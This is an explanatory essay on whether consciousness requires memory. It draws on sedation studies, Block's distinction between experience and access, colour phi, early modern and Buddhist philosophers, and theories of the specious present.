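# Does Consciousness Require Memory? Introspection, Meditation and Short-Term Processing

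## What "memory" and "consciousness" mean in the question

Philosophers have long asked whether consciousness requires memory, and psychologists and neuroscientists have since taken up the question. The question is whether someone could have an experience, such as seeing a flash or feeling a pain, if nothing in them retained it even for a fraction of a second. Some philosophers and scientists think this is impossible. They point out that hearing a tune requires retaining the notes that came just before, and several leading theories tie consciousness to the small store people use to keep a phone number in mind. Others think experience doesn't require memory, and cite people with amnesia, sights too brief to hold on to, and meditators who describe being aware of almost nothing. Part of the disagreement comes from the two words. "Memory" covers everything from a trace that fades within a second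 to knowledge of one's native language, and "consciousness" has at least two meanings that philosophers distinguish.

Sedation shows how easily the words "memory" and "consciousness" can cause confusion. Doctors often give midazolam, a sedative that also stops people from forming new memories, to patients who must swallow a camera on a tube. In Seoul, Hong, Jang and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Midazolam on Memory During Fiberoptic Gastroscopy Under Conscious Sedation*, tested 30 people having this examination. Right after the injection, each person heard six items making up a man's name, age and address, repeated until they could say them back word for word. They got an average of 4.0 items right on the first try. After the examination, which took about eight minutes, they could recall 2.2 items, and 26 of the 30 remembered neither the doctor's instructions nor any discomfort. All 30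 still knew what they had eaten for breakfast, what they had worn and how they had got to the hospital.

Anyone in the room would have called these people conscious while they were repeating the address, yet most of them could later report nothing about the examination that followed. In an account published by The Myeloma Beacon (2011), a patient given a similar drug for a different procedure remembered nothing and took a while to work out that there had been no general anaesthetic. The patient wrote of having been "apparently" fully conscious throughout, which is the right word because the patient knew this only from other people.

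The case matters more when there is pain. *Remimazolam for procedural sedation in the emergency department*, a 2025 study of a related drug in 103 patients, found that staff saw a pain response in 41% of them, though all but two said they remembered no pain. Those who responded but remembered nothing may have felt pain and forgotten it, or may never have felt it. In *Confusion of Amnesia, Analgesia, and Sedation Really a Safety Issue*, the nurse anaesthetist Mike Stewart (2000) argued against the saying that unremembered pain does no harm: "Pain, whether remembered or not, must be treated." This assumes the patient felt pain. But Stewart also notes that even sleeping patients move in response to pain, so a flinch does not show whether the patient felt it.

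### Experience and access

In *Concepts of Consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block calls consciousness a "mongrel concept". The word covers different things, and people reason badly when they combine a premise that is true of one with a premise that is true of another. Block compares this to the mistake of seventeenth-century Florentine experimenters, who had a single word for temperature and heat. When they judged a source's "degree of heat" by whether it could melt paraffin, source A came out hotter than source B, but B came out hotter when they measured how much ice each melted in a given time.

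A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like for someone to be in it. Block admits that he cannot define phenomenal consciousness without circularity, and that anyone can only point to examples, such as seeing, hearing, smelling, being in pain, thoughts and emotions. "Experience" here means phenomenal consciousness.

Block calls a representation access-conscious if it is broadcast for free use in reasoning and for direct "rational" control of action. He takes "broadcast" from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it spreads widely across the brain. He includes "rational" to exclude blindsight, in which people with damage to the first visual area of the cortex insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess well when asked what is there. Access also includes availability for report, which Block gives the least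 weight, even though report is often the best practical guide to access.

The Seoul patients plainly had access to the address, because they said it aloud. Block's point is that we have to infer that they also experienced hearing it. Most people make this inference without noticing, and it is probably correct. Block thinks a creature could also have an experience without having access to it. For example, a creature with brain damage might see motion, in the full sense that there is something it is like to see it, while the damage prevents it from using what it sees to reason or make choices.

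Access consciousness comes close to requiring short-term memory by definition, because a person has to retain a piece of information for as long as it takes to reason with it or put it into words. The dispute is over whether experience requires short-term memory too.

### The kinds of memory

"Memory" also needs a careful definition. Psychologists usually count as memory any state or process that results from encoding, storing and retrieving information. Klein objects in *What memory is* that, under this definition, virtually every mental state a person can have involves memory, which makes the term far too broad. If Klein is right, the claim that consciousness requires memory is true but nearly uninformative, because everything else the mind does requires memory too. To be worth testing, the claim must specify which kind of memory consciousness requires.

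Sensory memory is a large, rapidly fading store of what someone has just seen or heard. Thompson (2005), in *Memory*, says the visual kind lasts about a fifth of a second. During that time it holds much more than the four or five letters people can report from a briefly flashed array.

Working memory holds a small amount of information for a few seconds and lets a person manipulate it. Young adults can repeat seven or eight random digits, but the number is lower for coloured shapes. Scientific American's *How working memory could give rise to consciousness* describes a 1997 experiment in which people were nearly perfect at spotting a changed colour among one to three shapes and got steadily worse from four to twelve. The experimenters concluded that working memory has about four slots. Grouping explains part of the gap between digits and shapes, since a familiar string such as BBC or FBI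 takes up one slot instead of three. Some researchers reject slots and treat working memory as a resource that people can spread over many simple things or concentrate on one or two complicated ones.

Longer-lasting memory is classified by what is remembered. Episodic memory is lasting memory of particular events in one's life, such as this morning's breakfast. Stored knowledge, or semantic memory, covers facts, words and concepts that a person can use without recalling where they came from. Implicit memory shows only in behaviour. Thompson describes an experiment in which Carolyn Cave had people name pictures of common objects and tested them again a year later. They named the old pictures, including ones they could not remember seeing, faster than new ones.

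| Kind of memory | How long it lasts | How much it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory memory | About a fifth of a second for vision | Most of what was in view | A page of letters just after it vanishes |
| Working memory | Seconds, longer with rehearsal | About four shapes, or seven or eight digits | A phone number on the way to the phone |
| Episodic memory | Minutes to a lifetime | Very large, with no known limit | What happened at breakfast |
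| Implicit memory | A year or more in some tests | No agreed measure | Naming a picture faster the second time |
| Stored knowledge | Years to a lifetime | Very large, with no known limit | What the word "camel" means |

Temporal integration combines signals that arrive at different moments into one percept, as when a run of clicks sounds like a single buzz. Many people would not call this memory, but it involves some trace of the earlier signal surviving until the later one arrives. Some of the strongest claims that experience needs memory are based on temporal integration.

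Implicit memory, in the lower rows, shows that a person can have memory without any consciousness of remembering. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, trace much of the modern science of consciousness back to such findings, including that patients with amnesia responded correctly to things they denied having seen before. They also report that since the 1970s many researchers have equated consciousness with the contents of a short-term store. So some theorists think consciousness and working memory are identical, though nobody thinks this of implicit memory.

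Midazolam impairs episodic memory most, but in Seoul the nine people on higher doses also did worse at repeating the address at the start, with 3.2 items against 4.3 for the others. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the drug impairs working memory too.

### Needed for the experience, or needed to know about it

The claim that consciousness requires memory can mean two different things. If the requirement is constitutive, an experience could not occur without memory of some kind. If it is evidential, an experience could occur without any memory, but no one could know about it or report it.

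The claim that consciousness requires episodic memory is true as an evidential requirement on the patient who repeats the address. Without an episodic memory of the examination, the patient cannot say an hour later from first-hand knowledge whether it hurt, and has to ask the nurse or guess. The claim looks false as a constitutive requirement, because the patient was listening, understanding and answering at the time. Defending it means holding that whether a person felt a tube at five past nine depends on whether their brain went on to store the event. That would be strange, though the patient's own testimony can never refute the claim.

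The memory needed to provide evidence of experience also depends on who is asking and when. The doctor did not need the patient's episodic memory, because the doctor could ask on the spot. But the patient needed working memory to answer, because repeating an address requires holding it for a few seconds. The shorter-lived the type of memory, the harder it is to find evidence of experience without it. So amnesia is fairly good evidence against a constitutive requirement for episodic memory, but much weaker evidence against the other constitutive requirements.

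Hong and colleagues asked people afterwards whether they had felt pain or discomfort, but they describe no measure of discomfort taken while the tube was in place. Some of the 26 may have remembered no discomfort because they had felt none.

### Hobbes, Leibniz and Locke

Three early modern philosophers had already worked through much of this, though some of their claims were about having an experience and others about knowing of it. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Concerning Body* (1655) that sensing is a kind of motion. An object presses on the sense organ, the organ pushes back, and this reaction produces an appearance, which he called a phantasm. But stones push back too, and Hobbes wrote that he did not see how to refute philosophers who credit all bodies with sense if sense is nothing but reaction.

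Hobbes's answer was memory. In a lifeless body, any phantasm would stop as soon as the object went away, because the body has no organs fit to retain the motion. Sense as people ordinarily mean it involves judging objects by comparing phantasms, which requires retaining them, so sense "hath necessarily some memory adhering to it". This is a very early claim that memory is constitutive of sense. It is also partly a matter of definition, since Hobbes allows that a stone might have some kind of phantasm but excludes that from what he means by sense. A few pages earlier, he also makes an evidential claim, that we notice our own sensing by memory: "he that perceives that he hath perceived, remembers."

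In *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz held that every simple substance has perceptions, most of them never conscious, but he reserved the word "soul" for substances whose perception is more distinct and accompanied by memory. Fainting and deep dreamless sleep resemble the lower state, since we remember nothing and can tell nothing apart. Leibniz thought perception continues even then. We become aware of perceptions on waking from a stupor, and because he held that a perception can only come from an earlier one, we must have had some just before, "although we were not aware of them". For Leibniz, then, remembering nothing from a period does not prove that the mind had no perceptions during it. It is less clear how far these small perceptions count as experience in the modern sense, since he distinguishes perception from consciousness and classes them as unconscious.

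In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume I*, John Locke argued against philosophers who said that the soul always thinks, even in the deepest sleep, and that the sleeper merely forgets. He compared such a soul to a looking-glass that receives one image after another and retains none, and he doubted that nature would waste so fine a faculty for a quarter of our lives. Yet he granted that the soul might always think without always retaining its thoughts in memory. He only found it much more probable that the soul sometimes does not think.

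That is a decent argument about evidence. Locke's stronger claim is that thinking consists in being conscious that one thinks. This constitutive claim requires awareness at the time, but he slides from that to awareness "the next moment after", which is memory. The sedated patient was aware at the time without remembering later. The patient could answer questions then, whereas Locke's sleepers could report nothing even if someone asked them in the middle of their supposed thoughts.

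### What a person might need memory for

A person might need memory to be conscious at all, to have an experience with a particular content, or to be aware of themselves as someone with a past. People often show that memory is needed for one of these and conclude that it is needed for another. For example, hearing a note as higher than the last one requires some memory of the last one, but it doesn't follow that hearing a single steady note requires any memory.

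Hobbes tried to extend the memory requirement from the content of experience to being conscious at all. He imagines a man with good eyes and no other sense, who always looks at one thing that never changes in colour or shape. Hobbes would not say that this man sees, because always sensing the same thing is almost the same as sensing nothing. If that is right, all experience involves contrast and contrast involves memory, so being conscious at all requires memory. But it is not obviously right, since someone who came across the man halfway through might think he was seeing something very dull. The nearest thing to a test is reports of pure awareness, a state with little or no content that some meditators describe.

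The psychologist Endel Tulving called awareness of oneself over time autonoetic, or self-knowing, consciousness. In work that began with a 1985 article on memory and consciousness, he distinguished it from anoetic consciousness, which is confined to the present situation, and noetic consciousness, which goes with knowing things about the world. People have autonoetic consciousness when they relive a past event as their own or picture themselves in a future one. *Toward a Theory of Episodic Memory* (Wheeler, Stuss and Tulving, 1997) describes it as a way of mentally travelling back in time and links it to the prefrontal cortex. On this scheme, a creature could have experiences without any sense of its past. In *Episodic Memory*, Tulving thought that the selves of some animals are confined to the present in this way.

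Tulving held that remembering an event requires a special kind of consciousness, which he called autonoetic. The question here is the converse, whether consciousness requires memory. Tulving did not claim that consciousness requires remembered events, and his anoetic kind implies that it doesn't. In *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness*, De Brigard questions whether episodic memory needs even the autonoetic kind, and argues that the construct itself lacks validity.

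## How reports of experience depend on memory

The sedated patients in Seoul could repeat an address aloud, but most could later say nothing about the examination that followed. The drug had interfered with their memory, which is involved at several points between having an experience and telling someone about it.

### From an experience to a report

Suppose a driver sees a deer at the side of the road and tells a friend about it an hour later. The driver's brain retains the experience of seeing the deer briefly, long enough for other processes to use it, and then encodes it as a record that can last for hours or years. When the friend asks about the journey, the driver retrieves the record, judges what the animal was ("that was a deer") and finds the words. In practice the steps overlap, since people usually recognise a deer while they are looking at it, which helps them remember it. But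 any step can fail even when the earlier ones have succeeded.

| Step that fails | What other people observe | How it seems to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | The driver says nothing at the time and later denies seeing a deer | There was never a deer |
| Brief retention | The driver says nothing at the time and later denies seeing a deer | A glimpse at most, and a moment later nothing |
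| Encoding | The driver says "look, a deer" and an hour later denies seeing one | Clear at the time, a blank an hour later |
| Retrieval | The driver denies it, then remembers on passing the same bend | A blank, and then it comes back |
| Judgement | The driver describes a large dog | A clear memory, with no hint of a mistake |
| Words | The driver hesitates but can point to the right picture | Knowing what it was without being able to say it |

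Midazolam mainly causes memory encoding to fail. A driver who sees a deer and forgets it at once will sincerely say an hour later that there was no deer, and so will a driver who never saw it. A passenger who heard the first driver say "look, a deer" could correct the mistake, but a driver alone in the car has no such help. An experience that was forgotten at once and one that never happened can produce the same report because reports depend on what people still remember when asked, and neither driver remembers a deer.

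If a driver's experience of seeing a deer fades before the driver can say or do anything about it, a passenger can't help establish that it occurred. Even if the driver braked, that would not prove the driver consciously saw the deer, because people with blindsight respond to things they insist they cannot see.

Asking people about an experience sooner avoids relying on a lasting record of it. But the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne point out in *Time and the Observer* (1992) that asking very early disrupts the process the questioner wants to observe. If the question comes very late, such as the next morning, the person may have no story left to tell, or may tell one they have since tidied up.

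### Introspection as looking back

In the nineteenth century, the French philosopher Auguste Comte argued that nobody can observe their own thinking. One part of the thinker would have to reason while another part watched, but Comte thought a single organ would have to do both. He made a partial exception for the passions, which he assigned to a different organ, but he thought such observations had little scientific value and that nobody feeling a strong passion could observe it. He also mocked philosophers who told people to empty their minds of all activity and then observe what was happening in them.

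John Stuart Mill replied to Comte that people can study a thought through memory, "not at the very moment of our perceiving it, but the moment after". Someone who has just done a sum can reflect on how they did it while the impression is fresh. Mill wrote that we know our own reasoning either at the time or by memory just afterwards, and that either would be enough to answer Comte.

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), quoted both men and thought Mill's reply held most of the practical truth. But he agreed with Comte on one point, that a feeling must already be past before anyone can name, judge or perceive it. James distinguished having a feeling from knowing about it, writing that if having feelings were enough for knowledge of them, "babies in the cradle would be psychologists, and infallible ones". He argued that even present-tense reports come slightly after the feeling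 they describe. When someone says "I feel tired", their state at that instant is the state of saying so, and saying so has already weakened the tiredness.

On this view, every report of experience depends on memory, even reports that sound immediate. James concluded that introspection is fallible, like all observation, and that it is least reliable for weak feelings and for the order of very rapid ones. He proposed checking each introspective report against everything else people learn about the mind.

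James's point applies best to experiences that end quickly. Someone describing an hour-long headache can keep comparing the description with the pain, which is still there, and so relies much less on memory. James was describing a requirement for having evidence about feelings, since he thought that feelings exist in their own right before anyone looks back at them.

### Colour phi

Reports can also leave the original experience in doubt when the person's memory is working normally and the events take only a fraction of a second. If a small spot flashes and another flashes nearby a moment later, people see a single spot moving between the two places. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the spots were different colours. Kolers and von Grünau tried it in 1976 and found the effect now called colour phi, in which people reported a spot that set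 off red and abruptly turned green partway across. They could use a pointer to mark where it had changed.

People report seeing the spot move and change colour before the green second spot lit up. This is puzzling because, until then, the brain had no way to determine which way the spot would move or what colour it would turn. Colour phi is one of several postdictive effects, in which a later stimulus changes how people experience or report an earlier one.

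Dennett and Kinsbourne describe two ways this could happen. In the version they call Stalinesque, after Stalin's show trials, the revision comes before the person is conscious of anything. The brain holds back the red spot until the green one has arrived, fills in the movement, and then produces an experience of a spot that moves and changes colour. They compare this to the delay on live broadcasts that lets someone bleep out swearing. The person's memory is accurate, because they did experience the movement.

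In the Orwellian version, the revision happens after the experience. The name refers to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *1984*, which rewrites old records. The person experiences a still red spot and then a still green one, with no movement between them. Within a fraction of a second, a false memory of a moving spot replaces the true one, so the person is misremembering when they say that the spot moved.

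It might seem that we could settle the question by timing how quickly people press a button when they experience a red spot. In Kolers and von Grünau's experiment, the green spot came on 200 milliseconds after the red one, so the Stalinesque version implies that people experience red at least that late. Dennett and Kinsbourne predict that people would press just as fast whether or not a green spot followed. Deliberate responses are already nearly as fast as physically possible, so they can't include a 200-millisecond wait. The button press would therefore begin before the green spot had any effect, which seems to show that people are conscious of the red spot on its own and then forget it.

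But a defender of the Stalinesque version can say that people detect the red spot unconsciously and press the button before they become conscious of it in the edited experience. Asking people what they experienced doesn't settle the question, because an experience of movement and an instant false memory of movement would seem the same to them afterwards.

The same two explanations fit a kind of masking in which flashing a second shape just after a first one makes people deny that there was a first. They still do better than chance at guessing whether there were two. Either the first shape affected their guesses without reaching consciousness, or they saw it and forgot it almost completely.

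Dennett and Kinsbourne say the two versions match on everything people say and do, and on which events happen in the brain and when. The versions differ only on whether the false content enters before or after the conscious experience. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this "a difference that makes no difference". They think no future data could show which version is right, because there is no fact about which is right.

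### Counting the clock after it stops

The physiologist Sigmund Exner described a case that William James quoted in *The Principles of Psychology*. A person absorbed in something does not notice a clock striking, but just after it stops, their attention turns to it and they can count the strokes from memory. Budson, Richman and Kensinger (2022), in *Consciousness as a Memory System*, ask whether the person was conscious of the strokes when they sounded.

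Being able to count a clock's strokes after it has stopped shows that the person retained some trace of each stroke, but not that they experienced each one at the time. Exner himself wrote that in such moments "we do not hear the clock strike", which suggests that the traces were unconscious until the person attended to them. If so, the person first hears the clock after it has stopped. On Block's distinction between experience and access, the person could have heard every stroke and only gained access to them later. Budson and colleagues find that answer attractive but think there is a better one. They argue that consciousness first developed as part of the episodic memory system, which doesn't have to keep pace with events. That would explain how awareness of the strokes could come late, but it doesn't rule out an earlier experience that the person wasn't attending to.

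A clock's striking, unlike the coloured spots, lasts long enough for someone to interrupt and ask, "Do you hear that?" The person would almost certainly say yes, but the question would have drawn their attention to the clock, so the answer would not show what their experience had been like a second earlier.

*Subagents, introspective awareness, and blending*, an essay on meditation and models of the mind, quotes the psychologist Susan Blackmore's account of having students ask themselves "Am I conscious now?" as many times a day as they could. They reported that the answer was always yes, but they grew less and less sure whether they had been conscious a moment before. Someone who asks what they were conscious of a moment ago may notice a fridge humming and seem to remember that it was humming all along. Their memory of the hum is some reason to say they were conscious of it, but they have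 only just noticed it, which is some reason to say they weren't.

Blackmore argues that the brain is always doing many things at once, none of which is either in or out of consciousness. When people ask themselves what they were experiencing, they put together a story about it, along with a self who was having the experience. She concludes that there is no stream of consciousness, only the impression of one whenever somebody checks.

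The essay that quotes her offers another explanation, that a person can be aware of something without being aware of having been aware of it. It illustrates this with an imaginary robot whose central workspace holds one item at a time. The item is "it is raining" at the first step and "the battery is low" at the second. Unless some part of the robot happens to record the first step, the robot will later have no information that the rain was ever in the workspace. The essay describes something similar in people. Someone on a walk who checks back over the last second or so can find a surprising number of thoughts, most of which they would have forgotten by the time they got home.

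The students would be unsure if they had experienced nothing a moment ago, but they would be just as unsure if they had experienced plenty and remembered it poorly. Blackmore therefore needs a further step to conclude from their uncertainty that there was nothing for them to report, and Dennett and Kinsbourne need the same step.

### No evidence, so no difference?

Applied to colour phi, the argument goes like this:

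1. The Orwellian and Stalinesque versions agree about everything the person says, does and remembers, and about every event in the brain.
2. So no possible evidence could favour one version over the other.
3. If no possible evidence could favour one of two descriptions over the other, they do not describe different facts.
4. So there is no fact about whether the person experienced a still red spot and forgot it, or never experienced one.

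Premise 3 relies on verificationism, the view that a claim about the world is meaningful only if some possible observation would count for or against it. This view was popular among philosophers in the early twentieth century, but most have since given it up. A realist about experience can reject it, holding that whether a person had an experience is a fact even if nobody could ever find out.

The realist's strongest argument comes from ordinary history. On one afternoon in the year 900, an oak had either an odd or an even number of leaves. No evidence could now show which, but few people conclude that it had neither. Dennett and Kinsbourne seem to accept this about history. To explain their two labels, they imagine a regime that destroys or alters every trace of what it did. Nobody could then know whether it had staged a fake trial or had held no trial and invented one for the newspapers.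 They don't suggest that there would be no fact about whether anyone had appeared in court.

Premise 3 alone would make a weak argument, but Dennett and Kinsbourne have another reason for thinking that the question about colour phi has no answer, and it does not depend on verificationism. A trial happens in a courtroom, so the facts about it consist in what happened there. They argue that the brain has no equivalent place where everything comes together and becomes conscious on arrival. They call the mistaken belief in such a place the Cartesian Theater, after Descartes, who thought that the pineal gland was the gateway to the mind. Without such a place, they argue, "before consciousness" and "after consciousness" have no exact meaning at this scale. In their reply to critics, *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, they divide the single moment of taking something to be so into many "micro-takings",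 scattered across the brain and over time. They warn theorists against being misled by the intuitive distinction between conscious and unconscious takings.

That argument is much better, but it shows less than it may seem to. Consciousness could start at a fairly definite time without starting at a particular place. A party doesn't start at one spot in the house, yet it can be clear that it had not started at six and was in full swing by nine. If becoming conscious of something is a gradual process spread across the brain, there may be a period when it is indeterminate whether the person is conscious of the red spot yet. The colour phi question then has no answer if that period is longer than the 200 milliseconds between the spots. Dennett and Kinsbourne think the period can last several hundred milliseconds, which would be long enough. On a theory that ties consciousness to a sharper event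 in the brain, it would be shorter.

The argument also fails over longer periods, as they acknowledge. They would agree that you never experienced a woman in a hat at Sunday's party if someone planted the memory of her on Monday. So their view does not support the idea that pain a patient reports during a procedure and forgets an hour later was never really pain.

A realist can also challenge premise 2, because data can fit two stories and still support one more than the other. If scientists found a kind of brain activity that accompanied experience in every undisputed case, they could look for it in the 200 milliseconds after the red spot appears. Finding it there would favour the Orwellian version, even though someone could still insist that the activity was unconscious on this occasion.

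Undisputed cases are hard to find because researchers mostly identify them by asking people what they experienced, and people can only describe experiences they remember long enough to report. The activity that researchers find might therefore mark only experiences that people also remember. The realist may well be right that there is a fact about the red spot and still have no good way to find out what it is.

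### Dignāga's memory argument

The Buddhist philosopher Dignāga (c. 480–540 CE) used memory to argue that being aware of an object always includes being aware of one's own awareness. The philosopher Evan Thompson (2010) sets out the argument in *Self‐No‐Self?*. When someone remembers yesterday's blue sky, they remember both the sky and seeing it, without any extra act of reflection. A person can remember only what they have experienced, and the features of a memory come from corresponding features of the original experience. So yesterday's experience must have included an awareness of the seeing as well as of the sky. Buddhist philosophers who accept this reflexive awareness compare it to a lamp, which lights up itself as well as the things around it.

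Dignāga argues that if someone remembers an experience, they must have been aware of it when they had it. This makes awareness necessary for memory, but it doesn't follow that memory is necessary for awareness. The argument covers only experiences that people remember, so it implies nothing about a patient who has no memories.

One argument that consciousness requires memory combines two claims. Many philosophers think that a mental state is conscious only if the person is aware of being in it, and James claims that a feeling must be past before anyone can perceive it. If both claims are true, no state is conscious until the person looks back at it, so every experience needs at least a moment's memory. James avoids this conclusion because he thinks that people have feelings whether or not they look back at them. If Dignāga is right, the argument fails because the awareness is part of the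 experience and happens at the same time.

Other Buddhist philosophers rejected the argument. Śāntideva, in about the eighth century, imagined a rat biting a hibernating bear. The bear is unaware of the bite, but wakes in spring with an infected wound and infers from the pain that something bit it. In the same way, a person might see the sky without being aware of seeing it, later remember the sky, and infer that they saw it. Their awareness of seeing would then come from the later inference, and there would be no need to suppose that they had it at the time.

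Thompson replies with an account of memory taken from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. He thinks that the bear, instead of remembering, is doing something like working out from a postmark when a letter was sent. A remembered blue sky seems past, whereas a mental image of a blue sky would not seem past just by being an image. Husserl explains this by saying that remembering something involves representing one's earlier experience of it, so that the experience is part of what the memory is about. Thompson claims that awareness of the original seeing best explains what remembering is like, but he does not claim that this proves Dignāga's conclusion.

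The bear is a poor example of remembering, as later critics admit. But Thompson's explanation also has a gap, because even if remembering the sky involves representing an earlier experience of it, the person could be constructing that representation at the time of recall.

In *Speak, Memory*, Silins uses modern psychology to make this objection. People who hear a list of words such as "butter", "sandwich" and "rye" often remember hearing "bread" when it was not on the list. People also remember scenes from the outside, such as seeing themselves watching fireworks, although they never saw the scene from that angle. Silins takes these findings to suggest that people build memories out of whatever materials they have when they remember. If so, someone might accurately remember seeing something without having been aware of seeing it at the time. He grants that this does not strictly refute Dignāga,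 but thinks it gives good reason for doubt.

Defenders of the argument can answer that they mean only accurate memories from the person's original point of view. That excludes the word "bread" and the fireworks seen from outside, but it doesn't show that accurate memories arise differently from inaccurate ones.

Silins's second objection matters more for the question of unremembered experience. People remember only a small part of what they experience, so even a successful argument would cover only that part. Recent defenders have tried to extend it by saying that every conscious experience *could* be remembered. Silins replies that everyone can be tickled, and people laugh when tickled, but it doesn't follow that everyone is laughing. Defenders can strengthen the principle so that a person must have been aware of anything they could have remembered. Silins then gives the example of Eric,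 who rushes out with his earbuds in and misses a singing telegram from a friend. Eric could have remembered the telegram had he heard it, but he was never aware of it. Defenders can narrow the principle again, so that it covers only conscious states the person actually had. Silins sees no reason why the possibility of remembering a state should require actual awareness of it rather than just possible awareness.

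Silins also rejects the idea that remembered experiences are a fair sample of all experiences. If people can remember only the experiences they were aware of having, then every experience they remember will be one they were aware of, even if they had others they were not aware of. He compares inferring from memory that people are aware of all their experiences to concluding that all emeralds have been observed because all the observed ones have.

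This problem affects anyone who studies experience through reports, not just Dignāga, because they are studying only the experiences that people retained. If all of those experiences share some feature, such as attention or a sense of self, that feature might belong to experience in general, or it might only make experiences easier to remember.

Chaturvedi (2025), in *Recall the Memory Argument for Inner Awareness*, questions whether people remember their experiences at all, or only what they experienced. He uses the idea that experience is transparent, meaning that when people try to attend to their experience of the sky, they seem to find only the sky and the way it looks. If that was so yesterday, then remembering "how it looked to me" is remembering how the world appeared, and it gives no evidence of a separate awareness of the experience. Chaturvedi argues that even pains and emotions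 can fit this pattern, since a pain seems to be something happening in part of the body.

A defender might answer that every experience also has a quality of being *for* the person who has it, and that people remember this along with the sky. Chaturvedi develops an objection to this from Utpaladeva, a tenth-century Indian philosopher of the Śaiva tradition. A memory has to differ from the thing it is a memory of, but the quality of being for me is supposed to be the same in every experience, including the experience of remembering. Nobody could then tell whether they were recalling yesterday's "for me" or simply having today's. A feeling of pastness would not help them tell, because yesterday's experience did not feel past when it happened. Memory must have added that feeling, and it may also have added the sense of recalling an experience.

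Chaturvedi says that refuting the memory argument would not refute the principle that people are aware of all their conscious states, because the principle might be true for some other reason. Memory can also still be ordinary evidence of past experience, despite the objections. Someone who remembers yesterday's sky has good reason to think they saw it, whether or not they were also aware of seeing it. This evidence is fallible, since people who falsely remember hearing "bread" can be just as sincere.

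## Whether experience needs a stretch of time

People need memory to report an experience, but some experiences also seem to need it to happen at all. When a doorbell goes "ding-dong", the listener hears the second note come after the first and sound lower. If the listener retained nothing of the "ding" when the "dong" sounded, they would hear one note and then the other, but not the drop in pitch.

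Philosophers say that a succession of experiences is not yet an experience of succession. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010), the philosopher Barry Dainton imagines five people standing in a line, facing a tennis match with their eyes shut. Each in turn opens their eyes for an instant, then closes them. The group has five successive experiences of the match, but nobody sees the ball move. One person watching the match would not see it move either if each of their experiences disappeared completely before the next began.

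### The specious present and retention

Strictly speaking, the present has no length, because anything with a length has an earlier part that is already over. Yet people seem to hear a whole bar of a song as happening now. William James called the short stretch of time that people experience as present the specious present, a phrase he took from E. R. Clay. He thought people feel this stretch as a whole, rather than feeling its beginning, then its end, and inferring that time has passed.

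Marchetti (2014), in *Attention and working memory*, reviews research that puts the upper limit of this extended "now" at about three seconds. When a metronome ticks at a moderate speed, listeners hear the beats in groups, such as "one-two-three, one-two-three". When it ticks too slowly, they hear single beats that seem unrelated. People cannot tell the order of events only milliseconds apart, and a moment that short does not seem to last at all.

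Edmund Husserl explained the experience of a tune by retention, his term for the awareness of what has just passed that belongs to present experience. When a doorbell rings, someone hearing the "dong" is still aware of the "ding" without having to recall it. An hour later, the sound has left their mind and they have to bring it back. The listener is aware of the "ding" as just past, not as a faint echo, because a "ding" that was still sounding quietly would make a chord with the "dong". Husserl thought that each moment also includes some expectation of what comes next, often only that something will follow.

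Whether retention counts as memory depends partly on how we define memory. Husserl sometimes called it "primary memory". But memory in the psychologists' sense includes retrieval, and a listener cannot retrieve a note that has not left consciousness.

### Three models of hearing a doorbell

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts theories of how people experience change into three models, which give memory very different jobs.

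| Model | What hearing "ding-dong" consists of | Where memory comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot (or cinematic) | A momentary experience of each note | The listener remembers the "ding" while hearing the "dong", and so seems to hear a change |
| Retentional | A momentary experience that presents both notes in order | Retention of the "ding" is part of the experience |
| Extensional | One experience that lasts as long as the two notes | Not in the experience, though the brain may need traces to produce it |

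The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid held a snapshot view, on which the senses and consciousness are confined to the present instant. He concluded that nobody could observe a moving body "by the senses alone without the aid of memory". Philippe Chuard, who defends the view today, says that people never perceive change and only seem to, partly because they remember the previous snapshots and cannot detect small gaps between them. The usual objection is that remembering is much fainter than perceiving. A breaking wave looks as if it is moving, not like a still wave accompanied by dim memories of other still waves.

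The snapshot model explicitly relies on memory to explain why things seem to change, but it doesn't require memory for experience itself. A creature with no memory could still have the snapshots, and would lack only the impression of change.

On the retentional model, the constitutive requirement holds for experiences of change if retention counts as memory. Supporters of the model usually accept that anyone aware of one note following another must be aware of both at one moment. Extensional theorists deny this. They think that hearing the "ding" and hearing the "dong" are parts of a single longer experience, and that the later part doesn't contain a copy of the earlier one.

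The philosopher Geoff Lee defends a version of the retentional model by appealing to the brain. Cognitive psychologists widely assume that information about an earlier event can affect thinking only if some trace of it is present alongside information about a later event. Critics answer that the brain may also use processes that unfold over time, such as slow waves of activity. An extensional theorist could also accept these traces but say they help cause the experience without being part of it. Hoerl, in *Temporal experience and the philosophy of perception*, finds it surprisingly hard to say exactly what distinguishes the three models. Once everyone accepts traces in the brain, the models differ only slightly over memory.

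Seeing movement may need less retention than hearing a tune. Someone who stares at a waterfall and then looks at the rocks beside it sees them drift upwards without getting any higher. Robin Le Poidevin suggests that the visual system has one mechanism that registers pure motion and another that uses short-term memory to track changes of position. If he is right, a person could see movement in a single snapshot without being aware of where the object was before. His critics reply that even the rocks' apparent drift seems to last for a while.

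These arguments all concern experiences of change. To extend the memory requirement to every experience, one must also claim that every experience seems to take time, even that of a steady violin note. The philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy held a similar view, writing of "the necessity of flux" in experience. Another philosopher, McKenna, argues in support that people go blind but never seem to go "timeless". Some meditators say they have had timeless experiences, so the strength of this evidence depends on how good the reasons are for doubting their reports.

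### A red disc, a green disc and a yellow one

Laboratory experiments show that the brain combines signals over periods much shorter than a tune. In one experiment that Budson and colleagues describe, people who see a red disc for 40 milliseconds report a red disc. If a green disc then appears in the same place for 40 milliseconds, they report a single yellow disc rather than red turning into green.

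For the first 40 milliseconds, this display is identical to one in which the red disc appears alone. Then the green disc replaces it, and people report seeing yellow. The yellow depends on both discs, because the red disc alone looks red. Some trace of the red must therefore have lasted until the green signals arrived, as temporal integration requires. As in colour phi, it is unclear whether people experienced the red for an instant and lost it, or never experienced it.

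The brain needs a trace of red to produce the experience of yellow in this particular way, but on either account the experience itself does not seem to need one. A plain yellow disc would presumably look the same, with no earlier colour for the brain to retain.

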